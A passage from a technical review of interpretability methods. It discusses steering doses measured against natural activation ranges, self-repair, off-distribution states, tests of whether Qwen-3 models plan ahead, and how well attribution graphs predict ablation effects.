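The researchers also suspect a more general reason: the features may play the roles that the graph gives them, while the intervention captures only part of the mechanism. Constrained patching covers a limited range of layers, and other features with similar roles may stay active. The transcoder also misses part of what the MLPs write, with a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5% for the largest CLT of the 18-layer model and 21.7% for that of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that researchers add to a prompt often also have to be set well above their typical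 activations.

Researchers who find only some of the features behind an output need large factors to cancel the effect of all of them. Suppose that five identical features, each active at 1, promote the letter A, and the researcher has found only one of them. Ablating it reduces the total from 5 to 4, and inverting it reduces the total to 3. To bring the total to 0, the researcher has to set that feature to −4.

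If this explanation is right, even mild doses should have some effect on the input to the next step, and the effect should grow in proportion to the dose. An effect that appeared only at −5 would need another explanation, such as a threshold in a later layer or damage to the model. The results at −1 and −5 aren't enough to tell which explanation applies to "say _A".

No single factor is likely to suit every feature. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) searched for the smallest strength at which an SAE feature raised a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. At layer 20 of Gemma-2 2B, 88 of 100 features did so at strengths from 2 to 10, and the other 12 had not done so by 20, the highest strength tested. At layer 36 of Gemma-2 9B, 46 of 100 features had not reached that increase by 20.

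Features whose decoder vectors had close neighbours tended to work at lower strengths. Khan and colleagues suggest that pushing one such feature also pushes its neighbours. If so, a feature that works at low strength isn't necessarily more specific, because part of the effect may come from its neighbours.

### A common scale for doses

Steering factors are hard to compare because the same factor can be a small change for one unit and a huge one for another. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, measured each change against the difference between two natural prompts. They had the model judge statements as true or false. They used pairs of true and false statements that differed only in the fact asserted, and kept the pairs that the model judged correctly.

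Let p be a neuron's activation on one prompt and q its activation on the partner. Setting the neuron to a value v gives the dose

λ = (p + q − 2v) / (q − p)

A dose of +1 keeps the neuron at its original value p, and a dose of −1 sets it to the partner's value q. A dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint, where it no longer distinguishes the two prompts. Doses below −1 push it past q.

On this scale, the dose from setting a neuron to zero depends on its activations on the two statements. If the neuron is at 1 on the true statement and −1 on the false one, zero is the midpoint and the dose is 0. If it is at 4 and 2, zero is a dose of −3, which overshoots the false statement's value by the difference between the two activations. Replacing a neuron with its average over many prompts has a similar problem. The dose is near 0 on average but can be large for pairs with similar activations, because the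 formula divides by their difference.

The formula also converts steering factors for transcoder features. If a feature is silent on the partner prompt, then q = 0 and v = Mp, which gives λ = 2M − 1:

| Steering factor M | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose λ | +1 | 0 | −1 | −3 | −5 | −11 |

Ablating such a feature therefore already brings it to its value on the partner prompt. If the Texas features are inactive on the Oakland prompt, suppressing them at −2 in the place swaps was a dose of −5.

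### A straight line inside the natural range

Ahmad and colleagues studied one instruction-tuned model from each of four families: Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral. In each model, they identified a "core" of one or two neurons that favoured the correct verdict. Setting the core to its partner value removed 53% to 57% of the model's total preference for the correct answer.

However, all four models still answered correctly at that dose. For the three models with a full set of published doses (Llama, Gemma and Qwen), the answer flipped only between −1 and −3. The curve shows that the core accounts for about half of the preference, and that flipping the answer requires an unnatural activation. A researcher who tested only −3 would see the flip and might conclude that the core determines the answer.

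The main experiment measured how later units respond to changes in the core:

1. Set the core to a dose λ and measure the margin, which is the average logit of the correct answer's tokens minus that of the opposite answer's tokens.
2. Replace one later unit's activation with its value on the partner prompt, where the core has received the same dose.
3. Measure the margin again. The drop is the unit's contribution, E.

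A positive E means that the unit supports the correct answer, and a negative E means that it opposes it. Between +1 and −1, most units fitted a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the unit's contribution when the core carries no information about the verdict, and γ is how much the contribution changes per unit of dose.

Of the 81 units that the core could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines to results at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then used them to predict the results at +½ and −½. The predictions had an R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model (1 would be perfect). The typical error was 9% of the unit's response range.

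This is good evidence that the response is gradual, but not that it is exactly linear. As Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge, the held-out doses lie between fitted ones, where any smooth curve would be close to a line. The fit also needs separate values of "own" for true and false statements. With a single value, it fails in Mistral, where the held-out R² falls to −0.41, worse than predicting the average.

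The line stops holding somewhere past −1, where the responses level off. One late neuron in Qwen made these contributions on true statements:

| Dose | +1 | −1 | −3 | −5 | −7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured contribution | −2.86 | −0.50 | 2.93 | 3.95 | 4.08 |
| Line through the first two points | −2.86 | −0.50 | 1.86 | 4.22 | 6.58 |

Between −1 and −3 the response is steeper than the line, and beyond −3 it is nearly flat. At −5 it happens to fall close to the line, so someone who tested only that point would wrongly conclude that the response was linear throughout.

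This study tested MLP neurons, output channels of attention heads, and singular directions (the main axes along which a weight matrix writes). It did not test transcoder features, which have a threshold, so their curves may bend even inside the natural range. The researchers also used only one task and selected units whose outputs promote or suppress words such as "true" and "fake".

### Self-repair as standing opposition

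Ahmad and colleagues use the same experiment to explain self-repair, the tendency of other components to offset part of the loss when a researcher removes one. They argue that these components were already opposing the removed one and that removing it releases this opposition, although it can look as if backup components switch on in response to the damage.

The Qwen neuron lowers the margin by 2.86 in the unaltered model and by only 0.50 at a dose of −1. Its effect has shifted by 2.36 toward the correct answer, but it still works against that answer. It supports the correct answer only at more extreme doses, because it pushes against whatever the core writes, and the core now writes the opposite of what it wrote in the unaltered model.

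Ordinary ablation gives only two points, before and after, so it can't distinguish standing opposition from a backup that switches on. A backup would stay flat until the core's signal fell below some level and then rise, so the straight lines fit standing opposition better. Of the 68 units, 52 moved against the core and 16 moved with it, although that ratio depends on how the researchers chose the units. Seven attention heads in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, also followed the law on a different task, and all seven opposed the component the researchers changed.

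Some self-repair may be predictable from an attribution graph. Suppose A raises a logit by 6 directly and also activates B, which lowers it by 2. Removing A then lowers the logit by only 4, because B's effect disappears too. If the graph includes the negative edge from B, it predicts this drop of 4. If the transcoder has missed B, the graph predicts a drop of 6, and the smaller measured drop will look as though something had compensated for removing A.

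### States that ordinary text doesn't produce

Large doses can also cause off-distribution activations, which are internal states that ordinary inputs would rarely or never produce. Researchers often picture the natural states as a curved surface, or manifold, inside a much larger space. *Why Steering Works* (2026), for example, models the loss of ability under steering by assuming that states become less usable as they move off that surface.

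An unusual combination of normal activations can take a model off the surface, just as too large an activation can. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with natural states that fill a circle of radius r. The horizontal position of the rightmost point and the vertical position of the top point are both natural values, but combining them gives a point √2 × r from the centre, outside the circle. A place swap may do something similar when it combines active Dallas features with California features.

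Grant and colleagues also checked three common methods in real networks, including reconstruction with an SAE. In each case, the altered states differed from natural states more than natural states differed from each other. This difference is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but it could activate a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

Suppose that t, the amount of Texas in the residual stream, stays between 0 and 3 on ordinary text. A later neuron computes ReLU(−t − 2), so it is never active on ordinary text, but when it is active it lowers the logit for "Austin". If t is 3 on the Dallas prompt, inverting Texas (a factor of −1) changes t to −3 and gives the neuron an activation of 1. A factor of −5 changes t to −15 and raises the activation to 13. "Austin" becomes less likely, as the graph predicts, but partly through a neuron that plays no part in the normal answer. A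 dose curve could reveal the neuron's effect as an extra bend at a factor of about −0.67, where t passes −2. Factors between 0 and 1 can't activate the neuron.

The dose doesn't have to be extreme. Grant and colleagues built a small network with three hidden units, which assigns an input to class A if the units' total is above zero. They then tried to turn class B inputs into class A by adding the average difference between the classes:

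| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First natural A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second natural A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either natural B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, altered | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, altered | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The model classifies both altered inputs as A, but the first only because of unit 3, which neither natural A input activates. So the intervention's apparent success doesn't by itself show that the model normally uses unit 3 to classify inputs as A. The effect disappeared when Grant and colleagues moved the altered state to the nearest point between the natural A inputs.

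Steering a large language model can also succeed without matching its natural computation. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) steered a Qwen model and a Llama model with the average difference between two sets of activations. The steering vector for Qwen was 77 times as long as the median natural change and produced 54% of the reference effect. The one for Llama was 26 times as long and produced 82%. Vectors of natural size had very little effect.

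Replacing the activation at a single layer with the natural target also produced less than 2% of the gain from replacing activations at all the remaining layers. Later layers may still have been getting the original information from elsewhere, which would also help explain why interventions over a limited range of layers need large factors. The figures come from two selected cases of steering with whole vectors, so they don't carry over to transcoder features.

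Grant and colleagues ask how natural the resulting states were in Lindsey and colleagues' experiments, because those experiments used factors of up to 15. This concern applies more to the rhyme experiment with a factor of 15, which is far from normal activations, than to the citation experiment. The citation experiment used the replacement lookup feature at its donor value and a factor of −1 for the original feature, though the negative factor still takes the original feature outside its natural range.

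### What to report with a dose curve

A reader needs to know how each dose compares with the feature's natural range, which is its activation on the prompt for a suppressed feature and its typical and highest activations on ordinary text for an injected one. *CorrSteer* (2025) sets the strength of each SAE feature to its average activation on examples where the model succeeded. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) compares methods by the size of the change to the model's internal vector, because the same coefficient means different things in different methods.

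*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) checks the altered states directly. In Gemma 3, their lengths were 0.91 to 1.10 times the originals, close to the natural variation between trials of 0.90 to 1.11. Their cosine similarity to the originals, which measures how closely two vectors point the same way, was above 0.99. These results are reassuring but not conclusive, because the 5th percentile of natural cosine similarity was 0.997, so a value just above 0.99 would still be unusual. Neither measure can detect an odd combination of features.

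Experiments should include several mild doses. For suppression, factors between 0 and 1 keep the feature within its natural range and test the slope that the graph predicts. A researcher who also needs a factor of −5 can then show whether its effect continues the trend seen at mild doses. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compared an attribution score with the effect of steering in 756 selected cases. The two had the same sign in 753 cases at a dose of 2 standard deviations, and in 712 at 10 standard deviations.

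Side effects need to be measured at every dose because stronger steering often makes the text worse. In *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026), higher strengths made a model more likely to ask the intended kind of question but eventually reduced its fluency. Khan and colleagues had to discard about 24% of the outputs at layer 20 as degenerate. Simple checks can miss degraded text. For the disclaimer feature at a strength of 500, no answers failed a standard test for word loops and very short answers, but only 12 of 96 passed a stricter test for repetition and variety, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. For an attribution graph, side effects also include changes in features that should stay steady according to the graph.

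Finally, a control that uses a random direction shows how much of the result comes simply from disturbing the model. In the earlier worked example, inverting the Texas feature added the vector (−6, 0, −12), whose length is about 13.4. The control adds a vector of the same length in a random direction, at the same layer and token. For a supernode, the lengths have to match at every layer and token where the intervention adds a vector.

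Such a control also does damage. At the strength that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used, random directions reduced the Qwen model's variety of words by about a third, so the useful comparison is between kinds of damage. Suppressing three related features together filled 7 of 72 answers with meaningless placeholders. Random directions that disturbed the residual stream about as much did this in 6 of 2,400.

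Later layers may not respond to a random direction at all, so Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also suppressed five sets of three unrelated features, matched for size. Suppressing these sets produced no placeholders in 360 answers, but it produced broken text more often than suppressing the original three features (8.3% to 54.2%, compared with 4.2%). A researcher who counted only broken answers would have concluded that the original three features mattered less than the unrelated ones.

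## Tests repeated over many prompts and models

Most of the experiments so far tested one graph at a time, on features a researcher had picked by hand. Researchers can instead study a few graphs, write a rule that finds the same kind of feature on any prompt, and apply the rule to a whole dataset, so that failures are counted as well as successes. Hanna and Ameisen did this with five Qwen-3 models, of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, to test whether the models plan ahead.

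### Two conditions for planning

Hanna and Ameisen say that a model plans only if its internal representation of a later word has two effects:

- **Forward planning.** The representation causes the model to produce that word.
- **Backward planning.** It also causes the model to write something beforehand that suits the word.

Given "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent Austin at "Texas", and ablating that representation may stop it from outputting "Austin" later. This is forward planning but not backward planning, because the next word would be "is" for any capital.

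Predicting a future word from a model's activations satisfies neither condition. Hanna and Ameisen asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduces an animal, and trained a small network to predict the animal from the activations on the prompt's last token. For some models the predictions were fairly accurate. But when they replaced all of that token's activations with those from another prompt, the model usually kept its own animal, and switched to the other prompt's animal in fewer than 10% of cases.

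### "A" or "an" before the noun

The main task is choosing between "a" and "an" before a noun such as "accountant". A typical prompt is "Someone who handles financial records is". The dataset has 458 descriptions of professions and objects, of which 353 take "a" and 105 take "an". Each prompt starts with one completed example to show the format.

A model that always answered "a" would be right 77% of the time, so Hanna and Ameisen scored the two articles separately. All five models got "a" right on more than 80% of the prompts that needed it. Only the 14B model did as well on "an". The two smallest models never chose "an", though they often produced the intended noun when given the correct article.

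In the graphs that the researchers inspected, features for "accountant" activate features for saying "an". To find such planning features automatically, they required a feature to be active on the last token of the prompt and to meet one of two further conditions:

- It promotes the planned noun or the beginning of it.
- The noun appears in five of the ten texts that activate the feature most.

This rule found mostly the same features as the researchers' manual search. It doesn't use edge weights, so the experiment tests a general claim drawn from graphs rather than the numbers in any one graph. The rule assumes that the model is planning the noun the researchers had in mind. If the model is planning "auditor" instead of "accountant", the rule will miss the relevant features, making the measured effects too small.

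Hanna and Ameisen then ablated the planning features on prompts the model got right and amplified them fivefold on prompts it got wrong, letting the rest of the model's activations change in response. Ablation made the correct article less likely and amplification made it more likely, but these effects occurred almost entirely on the "an" prompts and were close to zero on the "a" prompts.

This asymmetry makes sense if "a" is the default. Removing the features for "therapist" leaves nothing to promote "an", so the model still outputs "a". The graphs show a similar asymmetry. On "an" prompts, more of the graph influence passed through planning features when the model was right than when it was wrong. On "a" prompts, the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction, although the models had about as many planning features there. Planning features never carried a large share of the influence,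 probably because much of it passes through features that promote articles in general, whether "a" or "an".

Amplification also worked in the 4B and 8B models, which often fail on "an". They have far fewer active planning features when they fail than when they succeed, whereas the 14B model has many in both cases. Amplifying the few active features often corrects the article, so the later steps seem to work already in the 4B and 8B models. At least part of what they lack is a strong enough signal for the noun.

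### Random features as a baseline

Testing ablation on successes and amplification on failures creates a bias, because even a random disturbance can mostly only hurt when the model already chooses the right article and mostly only help when it chooses the wrong one. As a control, Hanna and Ameisen multiplied random active features. This didn't improve the model's choices, so disturbance alone can't explain the improvement from amplification.

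The control matches the number of features but not the size of the change. Random features may be less active or have less effect on any output. A stricter control would use features for other nouns. On the accountant prompt, features for "engineer" should also make "an" more likely, while equally strong features for "therapist" should not.

Two other studies compare chosen features with a baseline. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) used objective criteria to select features linked to longer answers and more frequent use of the word "Wait", then measured the effects over long outputs instead of at a single token. Adding or removing random features had much smaller effects. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in image generators, used a stricter baseline of features that tend to be active together. In SD3.5-medium, features chosen from the graph were better at correcting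 a colour bias and less likely to destroy the pictured object, though they still destroyed a third of the objects.

### Testing for an intermediate step

The features for "accountant" could make "an" more likely in two ways. They might raise its logit directly, because their decoder vectors point towards "an". Or, as the graphs suggest, they might activate later features for saying "an", which raise the logit and so act as an intermediate step, or mediator.

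Comparing free propagation with a direct-effect intervention can distinguish between the two.

For example, suppose the logit of "an" starts 2 below that of "a". An accountant feature is active at 1, and each unit of it adds 1 to the logit of "an", either directly or through a "say an" feature. Multiplying the feature by five adds four units:

| How the feature acts | Logit of "an" minus logit of "a", before | Feature × 5, everything responds | Feature × 5, other features held |
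|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| Through "say an" | −2 | 2 | −2 |

If the effect is direct, holding the other features changes nothing. If it is mediated, holding them removes it.

The results for Qwen-3 were much closer to the second row. With the other features held fixed, ablation did less harm, and amplification hurt about as often as it helped. Most of the benefit must therefore depend on how later parts of the model respond.

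The experiment does not show which parts those are. Hanna and Ameisen credit the "say a" and "say an" features because the graphs show them between the noun and the article. But other features, or an MLP response that the transcoder had missed, would produce the same contrast. A researcher could test the graph's explanation by amplifying the accountant features while holding only the "say an" features at their original values. If the "say an" features are the mediators, most of the benefit should disappear.

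Chinese puts a measure word between a number and a noun, much like "loaf" in "one loaf of bread", and the noun determines which one is used. Hanna and Ameisen wrote ten sentences that called for different measure words, then suppressed the features for one sentence's noun and activated those for another's. The measure word changed to the expected one in 20% to 52% of swaps, with larger models generally doing better. Direct-effect interventions had about half as much effect, so some of the total effect passed through intermediate steps in the model. Yet the graphs often had no feature for producing the specific measure word. The intermediate steps may be in the part of the MLP outputs that the transcoders fail to reconstruct.

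### Where the rule stops working

Hanna and Ameisen tried the same approach on two more kinds of grammatical agreement:

| Task | Examples | Performance on the harder form | Effect of changing planning features |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a" or "an" | 458 | "an": above 80% only at 14B | Clear for "an", near zero for "a" |
| "is" or "are" | 360 | "is": perfect from 8B | Clear for "is" only |
| Spanish "el" or "la" | 411 | "la": never above 60% | Little |

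The "is/are" prompts are small subtraction stories, such as one in which there are five dogs and four leave. One objection to the main result is that a model might treat "an accountant" as a single long word and not plan at all. The "is/are" prompts help answer this objection because it is much less plausible that a model treats "is 1 dog" as a single word.

The Spanish result is harder to interpret because the rule found few planning features, which left little to ablate or amplify. The models may not plan the noun in Spanish, or they may plan it in a way that these transcoders miss. This null result is weak evidence about the mechanism, but it limits how far the English result generalizes.

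In another test, the researchers activated the planning features in the middle of simple children's stories, where the model had no particular reason to name a profession. The model often produced the planned noun but seldom put "a" or "an" in front of it. Hanna and Ameisen take this as further evidence that the features don't promote the article directly. The result also shows that activating the noun features isn't enough to produce backward planning. The prompts in the main task end in "is" and follow an example with an article, so the model is already about to choose an article, and the noun features seem only to determine which one.

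### Rhyming couplets

Choosing an article requires looking only one word ahead. To test longer plans, Hanna and Ameisen used couplets, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku had appeared to choose its rhyme before starting the second line. They generated 985 first lines and had each Qwen-3 model write the second. The 14B model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time and a matching vowel about 80%.

Their graphs suggested that the model plans little and starts the second line without preparing its ending. As the end approaches, "near end of line" features become active and make attention heads attend to the end of the first line and retrieve features for its sound.

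The researchers checked this on couplets that the models had rhymed. In all but the smallest model, multiplying the "near end of line" features by 5 early in the second line made the model rhyme more than two tokens too soon, and multiplying them by −5 reduced the rhyming rate from 100% to below 20%. The graphs can't show the attention step, so the researchers tested it separately. They found the five heads whose attention to the end of the first line fell most when these features were suppressed, then redirected that attention elsewhere. This reduced rhyming, but by less than changing the features did.

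They then tested for planning by replacing the rhyme. At the end of the first line, they multiplied the features for its rhyme sound by −3 and activated the rhyme features from another couplet at 7 times their original value. The larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases. That is not far below their normal rhyming rate and is good evidence of forward planning.

A change in the line's wording shows backward planning only if the new wording also prepares for the new rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original line and the line written under steering, then had the model finish each while they steered it towards the new rhyme. The model was equally likely to reach that rhyme from either line. Steering had changed the wording of the 8B and 14B models' lines more than random sampling did, but the new wording was no better suited to the new rhyme.

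There were some signs of planning over shorter distances. In a few couplet graphs, features for a specific word, such as "night", became active before the model wrote "in the night". In children's stories, activating such features sometimes produced a suitable phrase, for example changing "saw a cat and started to follow it" to "saw a cat in the night". The researchers counted a success only if the word appeared, the text made sense, and the model had adapted the words before it. Even the 14B model met all three conditions in only about 10% of cases.

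### Other tests of the same claim

Studies that don't use attribution graphs disagree about how common planning is. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) steered 23 open models with the average difference in activations between lines ending in one rhyme and lines ending in another. It found signs of backward planning in all 23, including Qwen-3 models and models as small as 1 billion parameters.

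The disagreement may come from how each group tested backward planning. Maar and colleagues removed the first line of the couplet and the last word of the second, then checked whether the model still finished with the right rhyme more often than chance. This test can detect even slight preparation for the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept steering, so they could have missed a slight effect of the wording.

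Maar and colleagues also shifted the choice between "a" and "an" in all 23 models by steering at the end of a question. But their steering vector is the difference between whole internal states, such as those for questions about elephants and about whales, so it could contain information about the article as well as the animal. Without a check like the direct-effect comparison, it is unclear which information caused the shift.

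In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) replaced the activations at the line break, where Haiku's planned words had appeared, with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the best layer produced the new rhyme in 63% of samples, with a wide confidence interval (48% to 78%) because the test used only five pairs of prompts. The same replacement had almost no effect in Qwen-3 models up to 32B and Llama-3 models up to 70B, even though the largest of these models clearly encoded the coming rhyme at the line break. These models relied on the rhyming word itself throughout. Most other models therefore don't use a plan at the position where Haiku's appeared.

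In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) ran an automatic test for planning with SAE features in Gemma-2 (2B). A feature counted as planning if it promoted a later word and if suppressing it changed the next word, changed at least one word in between, and removed the later word from the output. Of 60 programming tasks that the model solved, they classified 13 as planned and 11 as improvised, and left 36 unclassified. They found no planning on the carrot couplet from the Haiku study. The model ended its line with "a crunchy habit", but the features for "habit" mattered only at the last step.

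Those criteria are easier to meet than Hanna and Ameisen's. Almost any change early in a piece of code can alter what follows and so remove a particular later word, whether or not the model was planning that word. Nainani and colleagues excluded nonsensical outputs, but a coherent program that works differently would still count as evidence of planning.

### Two corrected sums and a change of planet

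A study can use a large dataset for one claim and a handful of examples for another. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* tested its classifier of reasoning steps on three datasets. On arithmetic it scored 92.5 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, compared with 76.5 for the best alternative. The claim that the graphs also reveal the causes of errors depends on two single-prompt interventions in Llama 3.1 8B:

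| Expression | Original mistake | Change to a multiplication feature | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (7*((5+9)+7)) | Multiplied 7 by 14 before adding 7 | Set to zero | 14 + 7 = 21, then 7 × 21 = 147 |
| (−(5+(4*9))) | Computed −1 − 41 = −42 | Amplified | −1 × 41 = −41 |

Both corrections are right, but they are weak evidence about the mechanism. In the first case, the feature is in the last layer, so it can only affect the output directly, not through later MLPs. If it promotes words for multiplication, suppressing it will make the model choose another operation, and addition was the only one left. A stronger test would apply one selection rule to every step that the classifier flags, then count how many mistakes the intervention corrects and how many correct steps it makes wrong.

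The paper also carried out its analysis on a replacement model, so the original Llama could respond differently.

*Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) has the same limitation. It extended attribution graphs to Gemma-3-4B, which takes both images and text. The researchers gave the model a picture of Mars with the words "This is the planet", suppressed the visual features for Mars in the middle layers, and activated the features for Earth from a second graph. The later features and the answer both changed to Earth.

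This substitution had a specific predicted answer, but Yang and colleagues judged their interventions only qualitatively. They acknowledge that quantitative evaluation is difficult because finding circuits by hand takes so much work. An automatic rule like the one for "accountant" would help, but it would have to recognize a feature's concept from pictures. They report that their maps of where the model attends in an image are sometimes hard to interpret.

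## How well graphs predict interventions in bulk

Nearly all the experiments so far changed features that a researcher or a selection rule had picked because they were expected to matter, so they can't show how well a graph predicts the effect of an arbitrary feature. To find out, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for a sample of 20 prompts.

### Effects on the output

For each ablation, they used KL divergence to measure how much the model's whole set of next-token probabilities changed. KL divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart, but it doesn't show whether the right token became more or less likely. If a model chooses between two tokens and gives the right one 90%, an ablation that lowers this to 80% has a divergence of about 0.04, and one that raises it to 97% has a divergence of about 0.05.

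They then compared three ways of predicting which ablations would have large effects: the feature's activation, the weight of its direct edge to the output, and its graph influence on the output, which counts all paths. Graph influence was the best predictor, followed by direct edge weight and then activation.

The three-feature example shows why this order makes sense. If everything is free to respond, the numbers are:

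| Feature | Activation | Direct edge to logit | Influence on logit | Logit lost when ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 2/3 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 6 | 1 | 6 |

Direct edges miss A and B entirely because both act through C. Activation does reasonably well here, but only by luck, because its units are arbitrary. Doubling a feature's encoder vector and threshold and halving its decoder vector would double its activation without changing its effect on the model.

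Ameisen and colleagues used constrained patching for these ablations and tried various ranges of layers. A range that runs to the last layer favours direct edges, because only direct effects can then reach the output. Influence can be the better predictor only when some later MLPs can still respond to the ablation, so its better performance is evidence that the longer paths in the graph correspond to something in the original model.

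This supports using influence for pruning, which only needs a rough order of importance. A researcher who ranked nodes by direct edges instead would throw away features like A.

### Effects on other features

The same ablations also test the links inside the graph. Ameisen and colleagues measured how much each ablation changed every downstream feature's activation, as a fraction of its original value. They compared this change with the ablated feature's graph influence on the downstream feature. The Spearman correlation averaged 0.72 over the 20 prompts.

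A Spearman correlation compares two rankings. It is 1 if the orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. If the two rankings are related in the way that two correlated normal variables are, a correlation of 0.72 means that, of two links picked at random from a graph, the one with more influence has the larger effect about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

That accuracy is useful, but far below what one would expect from a wiring diagram. In scatter plots for three of the paper's example prompts, relatively few links had high influence and no effect, or low influence and a large effect. Most of the disagreement is therefore over how links with roughly similar influence compare.

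### What a ranking can't detect

Influence has no sign, so the researchers took the absolute value of each effect before ranking it. The correlation would have been the same if every feature that the graph shows as exciting another had in fact inhibited it. Nor does a ranking depend on the size of the effects. Suppose that one feature influences three others, and compare two possible models:

| Influence on target | Change in a model that works as drawn | Change in a very different model |
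|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −60% | +9% |
| 0.3 | −30% | +8% |
| 0.1 | −10% | −7% |

The Spearman correlation is exactly 1 for both models. In the second model, two of the three effects go in the wrong direction and the largest is less than a sixth of what the edges imply.

The measure can also be unfair to a graph that is right. Influence depends on a source's share of all the input to a target, ignoring signs, whereas the measured effect is relative to the activation that remains once positive and negative inputs have cancelled. Take two targets with no bias or threshold above zero:

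| Edges into the target | Its activation | Edge removed | Influence | New activation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 4 | 9 | 5 | 0.56 | 4 | −56% |
| 5 and −4 | 1 | 5 | 0.56 | 0 | −100% |
| 5 and −4 | 1 | −4 | 0.44 | 5 | +400% |

Every edge in this example is correct, yet the source with the lowest influence has by far the largest effect. A perfectly faithful graph would therefore score below 1, and it isn't clear how far below. A fairer and stricter test would use the signed edges to calculate each feature's new activation and compare it with the measured one.

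### The part of the agreement that is automatic

Ameisen and colleagues ablated each feature with constrained patching over three layers, starting at the feature's own layer. Because the MLP outputs in those layers and the attention patterns were fixed, a target in any of the three layers after the source's received only the source's direct effect. The measured change therefore had to match the edge weight almost exactly.

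Such pairs are weak evidence about the original model, and there could be many of them. The CLT for the 18-layer model has 17 layers, which makes 136 pairs of an earlier and a later layer. In 45 of those, the layers are at most three apart, so about a third of the feature pairs would be in this group if features were spread evenly over the layers. The figure of 0.72 combines near and distant pairs.

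The short range can also make the graph look less accurate. Influence includes paths through intermediate features, and some of those paths run through MLPs that the researchers had fixed, so the graph predicts effects that the experiment blocked. The 0.72 figure could therefore overestimate or underestimate how well influence predicts effects when the whole model can respond.

The test was partly meant to check whether components that were inactive on the prompt react to an ablation and dampen its effect. Fixing the MLPs in three layers prevents them from reacting, so only the results for more distant targets can show whether this happens.

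### Comparing whole internal states

A graph shows only the features that were active on the prompt, and the correlation covers only the links between them. Ameisen and colleagues also ran a broader test, which compares everything that changes in the two models:

1. Make the same change to the local replacement model and to the original model, at a single token, with attention patterns frozen in both.
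2. Record the internal state of each model at every later layer.
3. Subtract each model's unperturbed state, which leaves the change that the perturbation caused.
4. Compare the two changes.

The unperturbed states are identical by construction, so any difference between the changes is a difference in how the models respond. The replacement model can respond by switching on features that were silent on the prompt. The researchers tried three kinds of perturbation:

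- **Encoder vectors.** They added a feature's encoder vector to the residual stream. The replacement model is most sensitive to these directions.
- **Random directions.** They added a random vector, which may fall in dimensions that the model hardly uses.
- **Upstream features.** They perturbed a feature in an earlier layer. They consider this the most natural of the three, since it produces changes most like those that occur on ordinary text.

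One layer after the intervention, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. For the largest CLT of the 18-layer model, the similarity ranged from about 0.6 to 0.8, depending on where and how the model was perturbed.

These two figures fit together. Let c be the cosine similarity and s the length of the replacement model's change divided by the length of the original's. If the error is measured relative to the squared length of the original's change, then

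error = 1 + s² − 2sc

With c = 0.8 and s = 1, this gives an error of 0.4. A replacement model would have this error if it got the size of the change right but its direction wrong by 37 degrees. For comparison, predicting no change (s = 0) gives an error of 1.

### How errors compound

The match got much worse over further layers. A simple calculation shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose that each layer of the replacement model turns the change by another 37 degrees, in a direction unrelated to the earlier errors. The cosine similarity after n layers is then 0.8ⁿ. Suppose also, for the last column, that each layer makes the change 10% longer than it should be:

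| Layers after the intervention | Cosine similarity | Error if lengths match | Error if length grows 10% too much per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.98 | 1.41 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 1.34 | 2.54 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 1.79 | 7.17 |

By the third layer, the small error in the prediction's length makes it worse than predicting no change. With the correct length, it would be hardly better.

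In practice, the predicted direction probably loses accuracy more slowly than this, because the residual stream carries much of a change forward unaltered in both models. Ameisen and colleagues found that direction got worse only gradually. Errors in the size of the change were far more serious, and they describe how these errors compound as potentially catastrophic. They suspect the cause is the local replacement model's fixed normalization divisors. When a perturbation makes the residual stream larger, the original model divides by the new size, while the local replacement model keeps dividing by the old one.

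A graph's prediction of how much "Texas" features raise "Austin" features a layer or two later has a fair chance of being roughly right. Its prediction for the output, perhaps ten layers on, may still be right about the direction of the effect, but the predicted size is unreliable.

Per-layer transcoders predicted direction about as well as CLTs. Their error was lower one layer later, but in the largest per-layer transcoders it then grew slightly faster. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that CLTs may have an advantage over longer distances because they make paths shorter. On the prompt about Copenhagen, the average path from the prompt to the output was 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. A shorter path has fewer steps where an error can enter, provided that the CLT's shortcut predicts correctly when the model is perturbed.

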